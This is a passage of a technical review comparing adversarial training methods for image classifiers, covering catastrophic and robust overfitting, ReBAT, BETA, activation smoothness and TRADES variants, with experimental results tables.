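Without rounding, the curriculum made the network less robust than standard training did. Batch mixing reduced robustness much further. The network kept 73.4% accuracy against PGD with up to seven steps, the range it had trained on, but almost none against the full set of attacks.

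The high scores with rounding deserve suspicion. The 16 values are about 17 brightness levels apart, so an attacker who can move a pixel by 8 levels can push almost any pixel to a neighbouring value. Rounding therefore does little to limit the attacker, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, which can make an attack fail if it does not account for this. AutoAttack's gradient-free search would not have this problem, but it came out two years later. The column without rounding is a better measure of the curriculum's own contribution, which is negative there.

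### Friendly adversarial training

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, base the attack's strength on when the network misclassifies the image. Their method, friendly adversarial training, checks for a misclassification after each PGD step. Once the network misclassifies the image, the attack takes τ more steps and stops. If the network never does, the attack runs for the maximum number of steps. With τ = 0 the attack stops at the first misclassification, and with τ equal to the maximum number of steps it is ordinary PGD.

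The reason for stopping the attack early is that full PGD can carry an image far across the decision boundary, into a region where the network also has to recognise clean images of another class. Inside a small network, the two classes were heavily mixed after 20 PGD steps but not when the attack stopped early. Stopping the attack early also produces a curriculum without a preset schedule, because the attack needs more steps to fool the network as it becomes more robust.

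On a WideResNet, friendly training raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 89.3%. Robust accuracy hardly changed, going from 45.8% to 46.1% under 20-step PGD and staying at 46.8% under C&W. Stopping the attack early also made it possible to train with twice the perturbation budget, which did not work with standard adversarial training. The resulting network had 87.0% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy at the usual test budget was 49.9% under PGD and 48.7% under C&W.

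AutoAttack gave a less favourable result. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, added the friendly stopping rule to otherwise identical PGD training of a ResNet-18, raising τ by one at two set epochs. They tried three timetables:

| Training | Clean images | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.5% | 52.7% | 46.6% |
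| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.6% | 53.2% | 46.0% |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.7% | 52.9% | 46.0% |

The loss of robustness is under one point with PGD-10 and about two to two and a half points with AutoAttack. *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation* (2024) offers the explanation that examples from friendly training and similar methods may be too closely tailored to PGD to protect against stronger attacks. Friendly training also never finishes with the full attack on the images that the network gets wrong, whereas dynamic training does.

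### One-step attacks from start to finish

Wong and colleagues used FGSM with a random start for the whole of training, clipping the result to the budget. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels, using 50-step PGD from ten random starts:

| Training attack | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 levels, from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| One step of 8 levels, random start | 85.3% | 44.0% |
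| One step of 10 levels, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| One step of 16 levels, random start | 86.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% |

The best one-step run took 12 minutes, compared with 69 for PGD. Wong and colleagues concluded that "defenders don't need strong adversaries during training", although their own PGD run was 4.6 points more robust. One-step training did produce genuine robustness, at least in small networks for handwritten digits. An exact solver proved that 96.8% of test images were safe from any attack within a small perturbation budget after one-step training, compared with 96.7% after PGD training.

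The two zeros are examples of catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks during training on one-step attacks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one case in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under the one-step attack, FGSM, jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM had been almost as strong as PGD, with the average loss under PGD never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM.

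The collapse happens because FGSM treats the loss as linear, and the loss stops being close to linear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this with gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. It is one for a linear loss and close to zero when the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment dropped sharply at the collapse, and they showed that a single filter in a small network can be enough to make the loss this nonlinear.

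One-step training allows such bends because it penalises the loss at only one point per image. For example, the loss might be 0.1 at the clean image, rise to 3 halfway to the limit and fall back to 0.1 at the limit. FGSM jumps straight to the limit, where the loss is only 0.1, so training does not correct the peak. PGD takes smaller steps and stops near the peak. FOSC would reveal the problem because the gradient at the limit points back towards the peak, which gives the score its largest possible value, 2ε‖g‖₁.

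Recent work describes the same collapse in other ways. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) likens it to a backdoor, with the training perturbation as the trigger the network learns to recognise. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets features that several classes share.

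Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the network's weights every 100 batches. Within one interval, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from this average to the weights after the collapse changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69–77% of the robustness. The training loss therefore did little to push the optimiser back towards the robust weights.

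That account is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that FGSM accuracy doubled, which suggests that the collapse improves the training objective. Label smoothing may explain part of the difference. Pan trained with strongly smoothed labels, which keep the loss high even on correct answers and so make relative changes in the loss smaller.

### Which repairs work

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that a random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. Wong and colleagues had thought that it helped by making the examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD example to a corner of the allowed box, which removes the variety, and robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training. Plain FGSM with a step of 7 levels instead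 of 8 did about as well as a random start, with 45.4% against 45.6%. A slightly weaker attack can therefore keep one-step training stable, but with a budget of 10 levels, training with random starts still collapsed to 0%.

Their own fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty when the gradients at an image and at a nearby random point differ. This keeps the loss close to linear, so FGSM remains a good attack, and GradAlign prevented the collapse at larger budgets too. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) got better results in half the training time by aligning the network's raw outputs instead of its gradients, and found that simply adding noise to the images also prevented the collapse. According to *SORA*, other methods adjust the step size during training, in one case with reinforcement learning.

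Pan repairs the weights directly, using a guard that measures accuracy under PGD-10 on held-out images after each epoch. If accuracy has dropped more than 8 points below its best value, the guard resets the weights to their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the guard, and none collapsed with it. Four runs are few, but changing the threshold in one of them gave more telling evidence. That run ended at 50.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.9% with a threshold of 10, which triggered the reset an epoch too late. The guard doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the running average eventually loses its robustness too.

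Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, compared more than 20 methods with the same network, data and training schedule. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages of three runs:

| Training | Clean images | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 |
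| SSAT | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 |

The plain FGSM result is not zero because the benchmark keeps the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images. LIET, a one-step method that Pan helped to develop, removes label information during training and came within half a point of PGD in little more than a third of the time. PGD without weight averaging reached only 44.3%, but the one-step methods all used averaging, so it is a poor baseline. Success on one dataset did not always carry over to another. NuAT, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images, reached 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, where PGD with averaging reached 26.9%.

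### Gradient masking and the training attack

Gradient masking occurs when misleading gradients make a network look robust. Extreme confidence is one cause, but the gradient can also point the wrong way because the loss is curved, or a step such as rounding can block it. The attack used in training is the worst one to test with, because the network was trained to lower its loss on exactly the examples that attack produces.

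Accuracy under a worst-case attack cannot be higher than accuracy on clean images, because the attacker can leave an image unchanged. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples was more accurate under FGSM than on clean images, which proved, without comparison to a stronger attack, that FGSM was not finding the worst case.

Attacks with several steps can also overestimate robustness. After the collapse that Pan studied, robust accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD broke the network. Cai and colleagues trained a network on house numbers with ten-step PGD and measured 88% accuracy under that attack, but 9% with 50 steps and 5% with 100. In the benchmark, SSAT's accuracy was 51.5% under 50-step PGD but only 38.3% under AutoAttack.

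Adding attack steps is therefore not always enough, and a different kind of attack is a better check. Croce and Hein found networks on which some of AutoAttack's components failed badly, but at least one always worked well. Components with similar success rates also often fool the network on different images, so counting an image as safe only if it survives all of them gives a stricter result. The same caution applies to choosing checkpoints during training. One of Pan's runs kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on held-out images after its robustness on the test set had collapsed.

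### A stage of training or a substitute

Pang and colleagues ran the cleanest test of starting with weak attacks. They raised the perturbation budget from zero to its full size over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs, then trained as usual. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.4%, 48.2% and 48.5% respectively, compared with 48.5% when the budget was full from the start, so the weak start neither helped nor hurt. Wang and colleagues used a different schedule, which keeps the budget fixed and stops the attack early. That schedule may still have a small benefit, but their evidence for one is mostly PGD results against a weak baseline.

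Starting with weaker attacks can still save time. One variant in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) begins with one-step attacks and later switches to PGD. The slower PGD attack then runs only in the later part of training, where its accuracy matters most according to Wang and colleagues' results.

Using a weaker attack throughout training usually reduces robustness. Friendly training lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by about two points and raises clean accuracy by three to four, which may be a good tradeoff for some uses. The best one-step methods come close to PGD because they keep the loss nearly linear or the network's outputs stable, so a single step finds most of the loss that PGD would find. This makes the inner problem easier to solve without weakening the attack, but these methods still need a stronger attack from time to time to check that the single step still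 works.

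## The case for stronger attacks and restrained fitting

Other researchers think adversarial training is already too easy, because the network fits the attacks it trains on so closely that it becomes easier to fool on new images. They favour strengthening the attacks or limiting how closely the network can fit them.

### Robust overfitting

When an ordinary deep network keeps training after it classifies every training image correctly, its accuracy on new images tends to hold steady or improve. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continued adversarial training can instead reduce robust accuracy on new images. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs against PGD-10, with a budget of 8 brightness levels. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at 0.1 and divided it by ten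 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on test images jumped to 56.8% just after the first cut in the learning rate, then declined to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

Robust accuracy fell on other datasets too:

| Dataset | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
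| ImageNet | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they continued training a published network with a budget of 4 levels. Its final accuracy varied widely from epoch to epoch.

Clean accuracy does not reveal the problem. On CIFAR-10, it rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, while robust accuracy fell by eight points. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined the test images that lost robustness between the best and final checkpoints and found that the network still classified the clean versions correctly. The decision boundary had moved closer to these images without crossing them.

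A stronger attack on the training images can reveal catastrophic overfitting, but robust overfitting is a separate problem that shows up only on new images. It can also occur in one-step training. Rice and colleagues prevented a collapse by reducing the FGSM step to 7 levels, but robust accuracy still fell from 46.3% to 40.2%.

"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" recommends early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint that does best on held-out images. With 1,000 held-out images, this gave a ResNet-18 53.1% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The paper also tests penalties on large weights, masking out part of each training image, and blending pairs of images. Networks trained to the end with these methods had between 44.8% and 51.2% robust accuracy, lower than with early stopping.

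Early stopping also removed the advantage of TRADES. Under the attack that Zhang and colleagues had used to test TRADES, plain PGD training reached 57.7% accuracy at its best checkpoint, compared with the 56.6% they published for TRADES. Their result came from an early checkpoint, and TRADES overfitted too when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

### Training as a game

*Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) explains why overfitting tends to start when the learning rate drops. It describes adversarial training as a game between the attacker and the trainer. While the learning rate is high, the two are evenly matched and robust accuracy stays roughly level. Lowering the rate helps the trainer, because smaller updates let the network fit finer detail and draw a complicated boundary around individual training images.

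In experiments that trained ResNet-18 networks for up to 1,000 epochs, robust overfitting never appeared while the learning rate stayed constant. It began as soon as the rate was lowered, regardless of the epoch. Dividing the rate by a larger number made the overfitting worse, over a range from 1 (no drop) to 20.

A low learning rate seems to matter more for overfitting than a sudden drop in the rate. Schedules that lower the rate gradually also led to overfitting, in these experiments and in those of Rice and colleagues. On the house-number images, Rice and colleagues saw overfitting before any drop, where they had started with a rate of 0.01, a tenth of the usual value.

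Wang, Li and colleagues tested whether the network was memorising its training attacks. They used the network from epoch 60 to attack the training images and kept the altered images it misclassified. Later versions of the network classified fewer than 25% of these images correctly if the learning rate had stayed constant, but most of them if it had dropped. That improvement did not make the network more robust on test images. Both networks had the same amount of extra training, so the difference comes from the learning rate.

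This test shows that the network fits its old failures, but not why that should reduce robustness on new images. The proposed explanation involves non-robust features, faint patterns that help predict an image's class but can be changed by an attacker within the budget. Suppose an attack adds a faint cat pattern to a training photo of a dog, and the network classifies it as a cat. After the learning rate drops, the network memorises this photo and learns to treat the cat pattern as a sign of a dog. Real cats have the pattern too, so an attacker can now make the network classify a new cat as a dog by strengthening a pattern already in the photo, which is easier than adding a foreign one.

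If this account is correct and training attacks often turned dogs into cats before the drop, test attacks should turn more cats into dogs after it. Wang, Li and colleagues found the predicted correlation across pairs of classes. It grew steadily after the drop and stayed close to zero when the learning rate was constant. General memorisation would not obviously produce this reversal, so the result is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the memorisation test is.

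Overfitting also depends on the strength of the attack. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the attack budget used in training from 0 to 20 levels and measured how far robust accuracy fell after its peak. The fall grew with the budget up to about 10 levels and then shrank. A weak attack leaves few misleading patterns in the altered images to memorise, while a very strong one creates patterns that the network cannot memorise even at a low learning rate. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* likewise found less overfitting with a budget of 2 levels than with 8.

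Others attribute robust overfitting to hard examples in the training set. The two explanations are compatible, since a high learning rate could prevent the network from fitting those examples closely enough to harm robustness.

### Restoring the balance

If the trainer wins too easily, strengthening the attacker should help. Wang, Li and colleagues increased the training budget after the learning rate dropped, while still testing with 8 levels. This is almost the reverse of a curriculum that weakens early attacks, because the extra difficulty comes late and goes beyond the test budget. They also used weight averaging and tested the averaged network. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

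| Training budget after the drop | Clean images, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels | 83.5% | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| 10 levels | 80.7% | 50.9% | 46.1% |
| 12 levels | 78.2% | 51.0% | 47.7% |
| 14 levels | 73.9% | 50.3% | 48.5% |
| 16 levels | 69.5% | 49.6% | 48.5% |

Training against stronger attacks reduces the fall in robust accuracy from six points to one, but much of that benefit disappears if the developer stops training early anyway. At the best checkpoint, raising the attack budget from the usual 8 levels to 12 increases robust accuracy by 1.1 points and lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points. With a budget of 16 levels, the best checkpoint is slightly less robust than with 8.

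Their main method, rebalanced adversarial training (ReBAT), restrains the trainer instead. It divides the learning rate by 1.5 on this network, where the usual schedule divides by ten, and minimises

CE(p(x′), y) + λ · KL(p(x′) ‖ p̄(x′))

where p̄ is the prediction of the averaged network. Unlike the robustness loss in TRADES, this KL term compares two networks on the same attacked image. It discourages the current network from moving far from its recent average to fit the latest batch. A variant, ReBAT++, also raises the training budget to 10 levels after the drop.

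| Training | Clean images, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 81.6% | 47.5% | 42.3% |
| TRADES | 80.5% | 48.1% | 46.4% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 83.5% | 49.9% | 43.8% |
| The same, with the smaller drop | 81.9% | 50.8% | 50.6% |
| ReBAT | 81.9% | 51.1% | 51.2% |
| ReBAT++ | 78.7% | 51.5% | 51.4% |

ReBAT almost eliminates robust overfitting and improves the best checkpoint by 3.6 points over standard PGD. Weight averaging accounts for 2.4 points of that gain, the smaller drop in learning rate for 0.9 and the KL term for only 0.3. The smaller drop also prevents most of the decline at the end of training, as the game account predicts.

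The gains extend to other settings. At the best checkpoint, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 51.9% to 54.8% on a larger network, from 24.8% to 27.6% on CIFAR-100, and from 17.3% to 20.5% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. An epoch took only about 3% longer than with standard PGD.

ReBAT makes the network fit its training attacks less closely. After 200 epochs, robust accuracy on the training images was about 65% with ReBAT, compared with over 80% with standard adversarial training. The robust generalisation gap was also smaller, at about 9 points instead of about 35. ReBAT would therefore look worse than standard adversarial training if judged only by training loss.

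### A better search for the worst case

A more effective search can also strengthen an attack without a larger budget. Xiong and Hsieh (2020), in *Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer*, tested this by changing only the step size of ten-step PGD. At each step, they started with a large step size and halved it until the loss rose enough. On handwritten digits, training with this search raised accuracy under ordinary PGD from 87.3% to 88.7%, and under the improved attack from 86.1% to 88.0%.

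Xiong and Hsieh trained a small neural network to choose the attack's steps, because trying several step sizes each time is slow. For each pixel, the network receives the gradient and a short memory of earlier steps, and outputs how far to move the pixel. All pixels share the same 120 parameters. They trained the network alongside the classifier to raise the classifier's loss, giving later steps more weight. They removed the constant terms from the network's equations because these would keep pushing the image away from a maximum of the loss after the gradient had vanished.

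This is feasible because the attack network always attacks the same classifier and only the image changes, whereas a general-purpose learned optimiser has to work on unfamiliar problems. The network raised the loss faster than PGD, especially in the first few steps.

They then compared networks by their lowest accuracy under any of five attacks. On CIFAR-10, the learned attack improved every combination that they tried:

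| Network | Training loss | Trained with PGD | Trained with learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Standard | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| VGG-16 | TRADES | 45.9% | 47.2% |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 45.1% | 46.0% |
| Wide ResNet | TRADES | 52.7% | 54.1% |

The five attacks did not include AutoAttack, but tests with alterations computed on a different network showed no sign of gradient masking. A bigger concern is that the learned attack roughly doubled the training time, even though each method took ten attack steps, so PGD with more steps would have been a fairer comparison. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to the attack's settings, with a second network that learns which settings to use as training proceeds.

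These methods both make the inner problem easier to solve and strengthen the attack. They are designed to bring the attack closer to its maximum, and FOSC is meant to measure how close it is.

### An attack that aims for mistakes

Robey and colleagues argue that the attack in ordinary adversarial training maximises the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search can fail. What matters is whether the network makes a mistake, but a count of mistakes jumps between 0 and 1 and has no useful gradient. The trainer and the attacker therefore both use the cross-entropy, which, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the number of mistakes. The trainer can limit mistakes by lowering this bound, but the attacker can raise it without causing any.

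For example, an attacker might have two possible ways to alter an input to a network with ten classes. The first alteration leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.11, another class with 0.09 and the other eight with 0.10 each. The cross-entropy is high, at 2.21, but the network still gives the right answer. The second leaves the correct class with 0.49 and one wrong class with 0.51, so the network gives the wrong answer, but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first alteration and so misses the one that fools the network.

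This can happen even when the network is linear and the attacker finds the exact maximum. Robey and colleagues give an example with three classes, whose scores for an input (x₁, x₂) are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker can move the input up to 0.8 in any direction. The cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97, but the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the network still picks the first class. Moving diagonally to about (0.57, −0.43) gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the network wrongly picks the third class, although the cross-entropy is only 0.92.

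The failure in this example depends on the shape of the budget. If the budget limited each coordinate separately, as in most image experiments, and allowed changes of up to 0.8, the cross-entropy would be highest at a corner where the network is wrong, and both attackers would succeed. The problem also cannot arise with two classes, because the cross-entropy then rises exactly when the wrong class's score rises relative to the correct one's. The examples prove that cross-entropy can mislead an attacker, but not that it often does in practice.

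Their alternative, the best targeted attack (BETA), uses the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. This difference is positive exactly when the wrong class beats the correct one. For each training image, the method:

1. searches separately, for each wrong class, for the alteration that gives that class the largest lead over the correct one;
2. keeps the alteration with the largest lead of all;
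3. updates the network to lower the cross-entropy on that alteration.

The attacker and trainer now optimise different quantities, so the game is no longer zero-sum. If each search found its true maximum, the attack would find a mistake whenever one existed within the budget. In deep networks, the searches still rely on gradients and can miss the maximum, so this is not guaranteed.

Robey and colleagues tested ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five attacks. The robust accuracies below are the lowest under any of the five:

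| Training | Clean images, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, best checkpoint | Robust accuracy, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 83.7% | 43.6% | 39.5% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.3% | 41.0% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.4% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.1% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

BETA almost removes robust overfitting, but with ten steps it improves on the best PGD checkpoint by only 0.7 points. It also takes much more computation, because it runs a separate search for each of CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes. The test attacks included only one component of AutoAttack.

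BETA also works as a test attack. On nine published robust networks, 30 steps of BETA gave robust accuracies within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's and ran about five times faster on average. The component of AutoAttack that targets each wrong class in turn did at least as well as BETA on all nine networks, so targeting individual classes was already effective before BETA.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting results from giving the attacker the wrong objective. But in the learning-rate experiments, Wang, Li and colleagues used the ordinary cross-entropy attack throughout, and their networks did not overfit while the learning rate stayed high. ReBAT hardly overfitted at all. The wrong objective is therefore not enough to cause robust overfitting. BETA may help because it is a stronger attack, which would fit the game account equally well.

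### Easier gradients and easier fitting

Most image networks use ReLU units, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 when the input becomes positive. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, suspected that these jumps produce poor gradients for both the attacker and the trainer. To separate the two effects, they left the network's outputs unchanged and replaced only the slope of ReLU in the gradient calculation with that of a smooth curve. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with one-step attacks and tested it with 200-step PGD, both with a budget of 4 levels:

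| Smooth slope used for | Clean images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| The attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Parameter updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Using better gradients for the attack raises robust accuracy by 1.5 points and slightly lowers clean accuracy, as one would expect from a stronger attack. A one-step attack with the smooth slope was indeed stronger, reducing an adversarially trained network's accuracy to 48.0% rather than 48.7%. Using better gradients for the parameter updates raises robust accuracy more, by 2.8 points, and also raises clean accuracy.

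The second gain suggests that better fitting is not always harmful. Using better gradients for the updates lowered the training loss from 2.71 to 2.59 and raised robustness. Training for twice as long with ordinary gradients also lowered the loss, to 2.62, but robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points while clean accuracy rose by 2.6. Because similar drops in training loss came with opposite changes in robustness, a developer cannot tell from the loss alone whether robustness has improved.

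Using smooth activation functions in the network itself, and not only in the gradient calculation, worked better still. With SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, robust accuracy on ImageNet reached 42.3%. On CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, Softplus, another smooth function, gained 2.3 points over ReLU, but SiLU did worse than ReLU and its training error was 4.1 points higher.

Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, argue that smoothness is not the important property. They trained ResNet-18 networks against PGD-10 and compared functions by curvature, meaning how sharply their slope changes. LiSHT is smooth but has high curvature, while SiLU has low curvature. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was:

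| Function | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

SiLU nearly removes robust overfitting by fitting the training attacks much less well, but its best checkpoint is less robust than ReLU's. A version of ReLU with a smaller jump in slope also prevented overfitting, although it is not smooth. When training uses a strong attack, low-curvature functions seem mainly to limit how closely the network fits the training attacks. In the one-step ImageNet experiments, by contrast, Xie and colleagues had direct evidence that smoother gradients improved both the attack and the updates.

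The case for restrained fitting therefore only partly contradicts the case for easier optimisation. It challenges the assumption that fitting the training attacks more closely makes a network more robust, since at a low learning rate a closer fit can make it less robust. It does not challenge making the inner problem of finding attacks easier to solve well. Line search and the learned optimiser both help the attack reach a higher loss, and the networks trained on these stronger attacks became more robust.

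Wu and colleagues make the outer problem easier, an approach for which the evidence is mixed. Their entropy reward could work by easing optimisation or by restraining the fit, since it keeps the network from becoming too certain about its training images. Robust accuracy on the training images could help to tell the two apart. If easier optimisation explains the gain, training accuracy should rise along with test accuracy. If restraint explains it, training accuracy should fall while test accuracy rises, as happened with ReBAT.

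## Does a lower robustness loss bring more robustness?

FAIT (the splitting method) and MER (the entropy reward) produce slightly more robust networks than TRADES in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but it is much less clear that the lower robustness loss is the reason.

### The main results

Wu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 100 epochs, using the ten-step attack with a budget of 8 levels. They divided the learning rate by ten at epochs 75 and 90. After each epoch they measured accuracy under PGD, and they ran AutoAttack on the network from the best epoch. The CIFAR-10 results below are averages of three runs, at the λ that gave each method its highest accuracy under AutoAttack:

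| Method | Best λ | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 9 | 79.4% | 48.53 ± 0.19% |
| FAIT | 12 | 80.3% | 49.41 ± 0.10% |
| MER | 21 | 81.2% | 49.04 ± 0.25% |
| FAIT and MER | 30 | 81.4% | 49.49 ± 0.37% |

The test set has 10,000 images, so FAIT's lead over TRADES is 88 images and MER's is 51. FAIT's lead is several times the variation between runs, but MER's is less certain. Adding MER to FAIT raises clean accuracy by about one percentage point but robustness by only 0.08, a gain far too small to distinguish from chance.

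On CIFAR-100, FAIT reached 24.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, MER reached 24.6%, and the two combined reached 24.8%. The comparison doesn't include plain TRADES. A version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights reached 24.6%, so any advantage over that version is at most 0.2 percentage points.

Wu and colleagues also tried three other networks on CIFAR-10, keeping the settings that had worked best on ResNet-18. Accuracy under AutoAttack was:

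| Network | TRADES | FAIT | MER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENet-18 | 49.4% | 49.6% | 49.7% |
| VGG-16 | 43.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 38.3% | 38.5% | 38.7% |

The new methods do better in all six comparisons, but only FAIT on VGG-16 gains more than 0.4 points. Tuning λ for each network might have helped.

Finally, they replaced the KL divergence with the squared error, an idea from *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022). This change alone gave 83.9% clean accuracy and 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, which is as robust as MER with the KL divergence and 2.7 points more accurate on clean images. Adding either FAIT or MER to the squared error raised robustness by another 0.4 points, but clean accuracy fell by 1.8 points with FAIT and 1.4 with MER. The baseline used the 2022 paper's λ of 4, while FAIT used 8 and MER used 10, so the larger λ may explain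 some of this tradeoff.

### At the same λ

Comparing each method at its best λ shows which one a developer might prefer, but it changes the loss and its weight together. Holding λ fixed isolates the change in the loss. The table gives the difference from TRADES, in percentage points, at each λ on CIFAR-10:

| λ | FAIT, clean | FAIT, AutoAttack | MER, clean | MER, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
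| 3 | +1.4 | −0.1 | +3.5 | −2.7 |
| 6 | +1.8 | +0.8 | +4.2 | −1.5 |
| 9 | +2.0 | +0.9 | +5.3 | −0.7 |
| 12 | +2.4 | +1.2 | +5.6 | +0.5 |
| 15 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +5.9 | 0.0 |
| 18 | +2.6 | +1.3 | +5.8 | +1.0 |
| 21 | +2.2 | +1.1 | +6.2 | +1.4 |

A lower robustness loss is not enough to make a network more robust. The results at λ = 9 are the most informative, because Wu and colleagues also plotted the robustness loss there, averaged over a thousand training images. MER had a lower robustness loss than TRADES, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was also lower, at 47.82% compared with 48.53%. Its clean accuracy was higher, at 84.69% compared with 79.42%. MER had therefore traded some robustness for clean accuracy, much as a smaller λ would.

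This does not refute the broader argument that the benefit comes after raising λ. The same λ also has a weaker effect on MER's less confident predictions. MER overtakes TRADES at high values of λ. At λ = 21 it leads by 1.4 points, but 0.9 points of that lead come from TRADES falling below its own best result.

In this comparison, FAIT has higher clean accuracy at every λ and higher robust accuracy from λ = 6 upwards. The evidence that it made optimisation easier is weaker, because Wu and colleagues compared the split and unsplit losses only on networks trained with TRADES and MER. To show that FAIT eases training, they would need to measure the unsplit loss on a network trained with FAIT. FAIT also trains on an extra, partly attacked copy of every image, which could help the way data augmentation does.

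### At the same clean accuracy

A method can look more robust simply because it gives up more clean accuracy. The next table avoids this by comparing networks whose clean accuracy is within about half a point. It includes a version of TRADES with the friendly stopping rule. The entries are accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Clean images | TRADES | Friendly TRADES | FAIT | MER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
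| About 83.5% | 46.9% (λ = 3) | – | 48.8% (λ = 6) | 48.7% (λ = 12) |
| About 81.4% | 48.0% (λ = 6) | 48.0% (λ = 9) | 49.4% (λ = 9) | 49.0% (λ = 21) |
| About 79.4% | 48.5% (λ = 9) | 48.5% (λ = 15) | 49.2% (λ = 15) | – |

The best evidence for the new methods comes from comparing them with TRADES at similar clean accuracy. At about 81.4% clean accuracy, FAIT leads TRADES by 1.4 points of robust accuracy and MER leads it by 1.0. The lead is nearly two points at 83.5% but only 0.6 at 79.4%. FAIT and MER therefore mainly reduce how much clean accuracy is lost for a given level of robustness, and do less to raise the highest robustness that training can reach.

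Friendly TRADES was no more robust than ordinary TRADES at the same clean accuracy, although its best λ was higher (15 rather than 9). The larger λ only compensated for the weaker attack. This is evidence against Wu and colleagues' view that a larger usable λ is a sign of progress.

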